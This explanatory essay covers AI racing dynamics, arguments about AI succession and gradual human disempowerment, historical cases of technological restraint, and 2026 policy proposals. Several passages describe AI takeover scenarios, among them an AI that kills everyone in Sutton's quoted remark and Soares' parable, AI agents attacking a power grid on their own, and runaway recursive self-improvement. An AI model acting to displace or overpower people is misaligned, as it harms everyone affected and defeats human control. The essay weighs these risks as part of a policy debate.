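All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do by pairing online participants as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

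The winner then risked losing everything, including earlier earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of being left with nothing.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups. They expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference. A separate test of people's appetite for risk also didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

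They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds were nearly twice as high. The paper's title refers to a weaker result. After rounds in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated difference was reversed. Nobody had predicted these patterns, so they still need to be tested in another experiment.

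The experiment also differs from an AI race in that its risk fell only on the winner, so the loser was safe from the rival's recklessness. It can show that people tend to go faster when a rival does, but not how they behave when one player's mistake ruins both.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also usually varied far more from one another than copies of the same model did.

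The researchers warn against treating these choices as strategy, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. When they tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on these choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when last than when leading, but the reverse was true when the instructions described a bold executive. The study is exploratory and does not justify using language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

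### The case for winning

Countries have a stronger argument for racing than companies do, because a country that loses may have no higher authority to protect it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this argument but sets it out carefully. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a democracy that holds back leaves the future to an authoritarian state, which could make its rule permanent and spread it abroad.

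American officials have made the same argument. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan said it was imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race.

Competitors also have reason to hurry because faster progress could bring cures earlier and give alignment researchers more capable systems to study. If AI begins to improve itself, a country a few months behind might never catch up.

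Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes his plan, in which the United States builds a "healthy lead", uses part of it to slow down at the most dangerous moment, and negotiates international safety rules from a position of strength. The 2016 model supports part of this, since a team that is far enough ahead can choose perfect safety and still win. But the lead has to be large, and the leader has to be willing to give it up. Amodei estimates that the United States is rarely more than a year ahead of China.

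### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting the assumptions behind the case for racing, and argue that a race would be a mistake even for the likely winner. A country that builds AGI first gains nothing if it then loses control of it. Even if the AI obeys, a small group could seize it and use it to rule everybody else. A rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before the AI is ready. Rapid change could also cause one social system after another to fail, or people could gradually hand over power to AI until they couldn't take it back.

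These dangers rest on different assumptions, so disproving one does little to disprove the others. To use an invented figure, if each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that haste makes these dangers worse, but they don't claim that all of them would disappear without a race.

They also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Their most important objection is that no government can be certain of this, and that its own behaviour affects what the opponent does. They would prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. Deterrence is the riskier part of this proposal, because if it means threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme, it could bring about the kind of attack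 they warn against.

Rendall and colleagues see further problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. For it to work, China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present one does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

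These objections weaken the case for racing more than the case against stopping unilaterally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. A country can refuse to do that and still build AI at a pace it considers safe, just as the slow developer in the worked game stays in business. Supporters of racing often argue as if the only alternative were to give up.

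### Missiles that did not exist

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. American intelligence estimates soon allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy promised to close the "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from new spy satellites, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about four.

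The missile gap was in America's favour, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Until then the race had existed mostly in American minds, but it became real when the Soviet Union responded with a large build-up of its own. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It also had other reasons for the build-up, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

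The worked game shows how a false belief can have this effect. Take the version in which a single fast developer brings the risk to 15%, with D at 400. Each developer should then go slow if it expects the other to, and go fast once it thinks there is more than about a 68% chance that the other will. If one of them wrongly comes to believe this and speeds up, the other has a good reason to follow. Each can then point to the other's speed as proof that it was right. (The mistaken race with Germany did not provoke a German sprint, because the Americans kept their project secret.)

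In a game of chicken, a developer who believes its rival is going fast will slow down. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles would have made sense if he expected the Americans to behave that way, but they built more missiles instead. A government that exaggerates its progress in AI to discourage a rival risks the same response.

It is unclear whether China is racing to superintelligence now. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that claims of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance come almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit when governments fear falling behind. However, Roussel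 and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. His announcement is weaker evidence about the Chinese government than about Alibaba. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing today, it may feel compelled to if the American claims become widely believed.

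The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, until satellites let analysts count launchers. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the models inside can do or how carefully their developers test them.

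## Replacing humans as a goal and as a side effect

Frontier developers are racing to build machines that can do people's work. If AI takes most jobs, it will have worked as its makers intended, unlike an AI that escapes their control. A few people would also be content for machines to replace humanity altogether. Others don't want this, but could help bring about a similar result through many small decisions that each make sense.

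### Machines that do the work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming people does not necessarily mean replacing them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But her time is limited, whereas a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle. If a copy can do an hour of an accountant's work for 50 cents, few clients will pay an accountant much more than that.

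Elsewhere OpenAI writes that AI should help people pursue their own goals and increase their capabilities. The same product can make one person more capable and replace others. Software that lets one lawyer do the work of ten also puts nine colleagues out of work unless clients want ten times as much legal advice.

Saving labour has usually been a benefit. A family that buys a washing machine saves hours every week, and countries grew rich partly because farmers and weavers learned to produce more with fewer people. But the benefit often came late to those who lost their work. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the industrial revolution ruined millions of people who worked at home and enriched the factory owners. In his account, workers got a fair share of the cheaper goods only after difficult political changes, and their hours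 gradually halved.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly everything, people will have few tasks left to move to. Moravec also saw that replacing workers could leave businesses short of customers. Factory workers spend their wages on haircuts and concerts, which gives barbers and musicians the money to buy what the factories make. If robots replaced all the factory workers, that spending would stop, and warehouses might fill with goods that hardly anyone could afford.

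Moravec's solution was to tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Under either plan, people could lose their jobs and still be better off. Moravec expected voters to insist on something like this, so he was relying on governments to keep obeying voters whose work they no longer needed.

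### Humanity's heirs

Moravec thought machines would eventually replace people, not just support them in retirement. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he foresaw a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but said this would not be oblivion. He reasoned that people pass on culture as well as genes, and already keep much of their culture in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without human bodies. Someone who cares mainly about what humanity has learned and made could then see the machines as humanity's heirs.

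In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, he called the robots "a continuation of us". He said they would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison works only if the machines leave room for people, as children usually do for their parents.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) proposed reserving the earth for humans. Machines there would have no vote, and engineers would build them to obey the law and enjoy serving. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent machine would have to give up human legal status, take a severance payment and leave the planet. In space, they would compete freely, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten. Moravec suggested that law-abiding companies on earth could defend it against them, but he did not explain why companies held back by taxes and rules would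 defeat opponents free of both.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, pioneered reinforcement learning, the method of training a program through rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
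2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries and a system's power also depends on what it has access to. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would be much further ahead of us than any genius. But even if all four steps are right, they don't make succession good. People go to the doctor to delay death even though it is inevitable. It also matters a great deal whether succession happens in twenty years or in two thousand.

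Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he would count building one as a triumph. He sees the move from living things that copy themselves to designed beings as the start of the universe's fourth great stage, after dust, stars and life. He thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change, and that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he wrote that people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

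Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find kinship reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. A Russian who thought the tsar was governing badly still had good reason to ask what would replace him. Patel wanted to give AI sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether any values were universal, then suggested that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to combine with his first step, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can volunteer on its behalf.

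### A quarrel at a birthday party

Google co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person said to hold a similar view. The best-known account comes from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, and Isaacson got it from Musk. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* retells it. At his birthday party in 2013, Musk warned that without safeguards AI might replace humans. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk answered that he liked humanity.

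*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, dates Musk's party to July 2015. In its account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. He reportedly insisted that people should pursue this utopia.

The two-year difference affects whether the quarrel can explain Musk's opposition to Google buying DeepMind. According to Fortune (2023), which also draws on Isaacson, Musk urged Demis Hassabis soon after the quarrel not to sell DeepMind, his company, to Google, because he thought Page should not control the future of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so an argument in 2015 cannot have been Musk's reason, though the two men may have argued more than once. Musk went on to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and the story presents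 him as humanity's defender. The story is therefore weak evidence of what Page believed, and a remark made in a heated argument may not have been his considered view.

### What a successor might lack

People can oppose replacing humans without thinking that only humans matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence. In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they would consider a future locked into present human values dystopian. They oppose building it now because they expect the result to be terrible for nearly every kind of mind.

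Some critics of replacing humans with AI argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and turns galaxies into puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but nobody is there to watch them, and the AI feels nothing. An AI with no interest in variety could also prevent other civilisations from arising, including the strange and wonderful ones that supporters of replacement hope for.

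There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so we don't know whether replacing humans would leave a universe without conscious beings. That uncertainty is still a reason to wait. Humans could build a successor later, once they know more about what it would experience, but they could not correct the mistake after unfeeling machines had replaced them.

People alive today can also object to being replaced without claiming that their successors' lives are worth less. Moravec's plan largely avoids this objection because people keep the earth and their pensions, but a scenario that Sutton once raised does not. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him imagining that AIs take over and kill us all, then asking whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". One can accept that something else will come after humans and still object to the killing. Even a developer who was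 certain that his successor was superior would be making the choice for billions of people who had not agreed to it.

Support for succession appears to be rare, but the evidence is poor. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people don't hold this view but some top researchers and executives do, and they give no figures for either group. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) cites a press report that effective accelerationists, members of an online movement for faster technological progress, do not care whether AI replaces humans. We know that some people hold the view from a few professors, a second-hand account of a quarrel and a website, but we don't know how many AI developers share it.

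Journalists repeat shocking remarks more often than dull ones, which makes the wish to replace humanity look more common than it is. But employees who have this wish have good reason to keep quiet about it, which makes it look rarer. The main question in the AI Impacts survey was how likely extinction or disempowerment was, not whether researchers would mind. On this evidence, a few people work on AI because they want to replace humanity, but there is no sign that most do.

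### Displacement that nobody chooses

Humans could also be displaced without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through the ordinary adoption of AI, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or machines plotting to take over.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also need people to function. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs guards. Harmful ideologies have limits too, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

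AI weakens governments' dependence on workers. In a hypothetical example, a government raises 100 in taxes, 80 of it from wages, so a general strike would cost it 80% of its income. Years later it raises 200, mostly from AI companies, and only 10 comes from wages, so the same strike would cost it 5%. The workers can still vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them. If its police and soldiers are also automated, it need not worry that they will refuse orders.

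AI also makes institutions better at achieving whatever they already reward, including things that are bad for people. A company that profits from keeping viewers hooked on videos will use AI to keep them watching longer. A problem in one institution also spreads to others, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which lets them automate and profit more.

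In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which could lead to extinction. Absolute disempowerment is much more speculative, because governments would have to let their citizens go hungry amid enormous wealth.

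People can replace human workers without bad intentions. A manager who automates the jobs of ten clerks saves their wages, while workers in general, most of whom he will never meet, lose bargaining power. If he keeps the clerks, a competitor with lower costs may take his customers.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not notice and stop their own replacement, because its early stages may look like prosperity. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while companies still need people for some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore see little reason to object until they had lost most of their influence.

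Perhaps one institution could correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money, which would solve the problem of income. But people who once supported the government with their taxes would now depend on it for their living, which would give it more power over them and leave them less able to influence it.

Some oil-rich countries already live partly this way. Moravec cited Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of a good life without much work, because they had spread their oil wealth widely and provided free health care, education and undemanding government jobs. Kulveit and colleagues treat states that live on oil income as a warning, because their rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Both can be right, since people can be comfortable and have little say in how they are governed.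 Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens to work and pay tax.

Well-aligned AI might also warn people in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from human interests. An AI that works for a bank will warn the bank, so ordinary people would need their own advisers, about as capable as the bank's, and some means of acting on the advice.

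In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader objection that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does, and calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

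He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But he goes too far in suggesting that the scenario leaves no room for opposition, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and argue that AI-assisted policing could defeat it. His correction is also not especially comforting, since it replaces quiet decline with possible serious conflict. People have begun to resist, including at a March Against AI Extinction in London in November 2026. However, gradual replacement, such as a bank adopting new customer service software, is harder to protest than extinction.

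### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Outsiders had not yet verified the proof, but Wang took it as a sign that AI no longer lacked intelligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He expected AI to automate AI research soon because he considered such research much less demanding than the proof.

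In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta's AI chief says it is hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. He thus rejected Sutton's view while working at a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

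Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post. But in a reply quoted by Common Dreams, he noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. He thought democratic government should set the agenda and public debate should stop following the AI industry's lead. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a similar halt with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the premise, saying superintelligence was not coming and the danger lay in the people who control the software.

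In a follow-up post, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Doing so could slow the runaway progress Wang fears most, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because customers will use an AI that serves them very well instead of hiring a person.

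## When dangerous technologies were stopped or limited

Alexandr Wang called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, but many people in his industry do assume it. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent something, sooner or later someone will. That claim is almost impossible to refute, because someone could always do it later. It is more useful to ask whether people have ever stopped a dangerous technology, or delayed it long enough to make it safer. They have tried many times, and five of those attempts differ enough to be worth comparing.

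### Uranium research, 1939

Leo Szilard needed a few dozen physicists in America, France, Britain and Denmark to agree to keep uranium research secret. He was asking them to give up credit for a great discovery, and he could not check what they did or punish anyone who published, so Frédéric Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better because it relied on a few journal editors rather than dozens of competing scientists. In 1940 American editors began sending papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which asked researchers to postpone publication. That spring, at Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists relied on their own faulty measurement of graphite and chose heavy water instead, which they could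 get in quantity from only one plant, in Norway. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

But secrecy can itself reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### Recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks.

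As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They put off the most dangerous experiments.

The year after the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants, and local committees checked the laboratories. The rules did not bind private companies, though most followed them. Years of experiments turned up no unusual danger, so officials relaxed the rules. Biologists had given up some months of work, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar succeeded in delaying a technology that nobody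 there had set out to stop for good.

### Biological weapons, 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and nearly every country has since joined.

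The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did President Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible.

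In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' secrets. Even so, no state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the treaty took effect. The treaty may be part of the reason, but armies also had little use for a weapon that might infect their own soldiers.

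The Soviet deception over biological weapons did the United States little military harm because Nixon had given up weapons he thought he could do without. A country that expected to lose everything if a rival cheated would not have signed the treaty on those terms.

### CFCs, 1987

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the five. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In September 1987, 24 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole over Antarctica, but they could all see it in the measurements.

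DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes for CFCs within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Rules that applied to every manufacturer suited DuPont because it expected to lead in the replacements. Governments then tightened the Montreal Protocol until it required rich countries to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996 and other countries to do so by 2010.

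The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund to convert their factories. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Governments report how much they produce of the gases that deplete the ozone layer, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions fell again. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful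 greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

### Mirror bacteria, 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from the left-handed form of amino acids. A bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. It could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

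In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about the danger of mirror bacteria and published an accompanying 299-page technical report. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for attempts. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to create a mirror cell and stopped. Under their proposal, researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

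Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research on mirror life should be off limits. They disagreed, for example, about whether to allow the creation of a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, so making a mirror one would be an important step towards a whole mirror organism. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. There is no treaty or inspectorate, and nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium. It is too early to credit the warnings for this, because the scientists estimated that making one would take at least a decade anyway. But they warned of the danger before any company had customers for the product, which is very rare.

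### What made restraint easier

The table compares the five attempts on five conditions that could make restraint easier.

| Case | Few producers | Substitute | Visible harm | Checks | Small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium research | Yes | No | No | None | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, at first | Weakened bacteria | No | Grant rules, local committees | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Few large programmes | Nuclear weapons, for some | From natural epidemics | None that worked | For the United States |
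| CFCs | Yes | Within a few years | Ozone hole | Reports, air measurements | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Ordinary bacteria, mirror molecules | No | None | Yes |

These five cases are too few to prove which conditions matter, and they are not a random sample. Still, restraint went furthest where people gave up little. Having few producers helps, but it was not enough in 1939, when each had a strong reason to publish. Visible harm seems to help but not to be essential, since biologists paused in 1974 before anyone had fallen ill. Checks on compliance matter most when someone badly wants to cheat, as Soviet leaders did.

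People don't always build what they can. Berg postponed an experiment he knew how to do, and companies dismantled a profitable industry, although Soviet scientists built the weapons their government had renounced. Whether people can show the same restraint with frontier AI depends partly on how well it meets the five conditions.

AI meets the first condition fairly well. A few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. This advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper, and it doesn't apply to models whose weights are already public.

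Superintelligence also has partial substitutes. Specialised programs can predict the shapes of proteins or read medical scans without being able to run a company, and customers could keep using today's general models. But a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage will not accept these substitutes.

The visible harm from AI so far is modest. The attack on Hugging Face was a real example of a fault that had been theoretical, much as the ozone hole was real evidence for a chemical theory. But people saw the ozone hole while they could still repair the damage, whereas if they lost control of AI suddenly, the first unmistakable sign might come too late for that.

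Compliance with a limit on AI training would be hard to check. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, so inspectors could count their chips. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and unlike CFC production, a secret training run releases no gas that a distant laboratory could detect. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, because an ordinary vaccine factory can also grow anthrax.

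People would also lose far more by giving up AI than they did by giving up CFCs. Supporters expect AI to produce cures, governments expect it to give them power, and investors have already committed enormous sums. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, and notes that AI shares fell when company leaders called for a slowdown. This is the worst match of the five, and it suggests that people are more likely to accept limits on the pace of AI, or on its most dangerous forms, than a complete halt.

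### Voluntary efforts in 2026

The campaign for limits gained support from inside the industry in July, when employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the end of the month it had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". This was a more modest request than a call to slow down, which is how people often describe it. The signatories thought the world might need more time and did not yet have a way to get it.

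On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the four layers of protection they promised. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

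The accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting without signing. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, its own tests.

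The companies met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the later date. These deadlines make the accord easier to judge because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, even if they cannot see what the auditor finds.

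In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither country has agreed to limit what it builds. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, for example, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to develop the idea at a summit on 18 and 19 November. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

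### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for an American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
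4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The fourth principle is the most original. Amodei compares its wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. Suppose each new model doubled the speed of AI research, and the first took 12 months to build. The next would take six months, then three, then one and a half, and the total would never exceed 24 months, however many models the company built. In reality something else would slow the process down, but people would still have less and less time to examine each model.

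A 60-day wait limits this loop to at most about six turns a year. A 90-day wait allows about four, and Anthropic's own 14-day version allows about 26. Researchers can use the time to study the new model before it helps to build its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic exempts safety research from its waiting period, and an agency could extend the one Amodei wants written into law.

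Six turns a year would still be very fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the waiting period, which would prevent a runaway loop but might hardly affect the present pace. The fifth principle could slow progress more, depending on where legislators set the limits.

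OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence, published the same day, depends on detecting when a model has reached a new capability threshold. OpenAI favours doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the square root of 1/16) and the perplexity is its inverse, 4.

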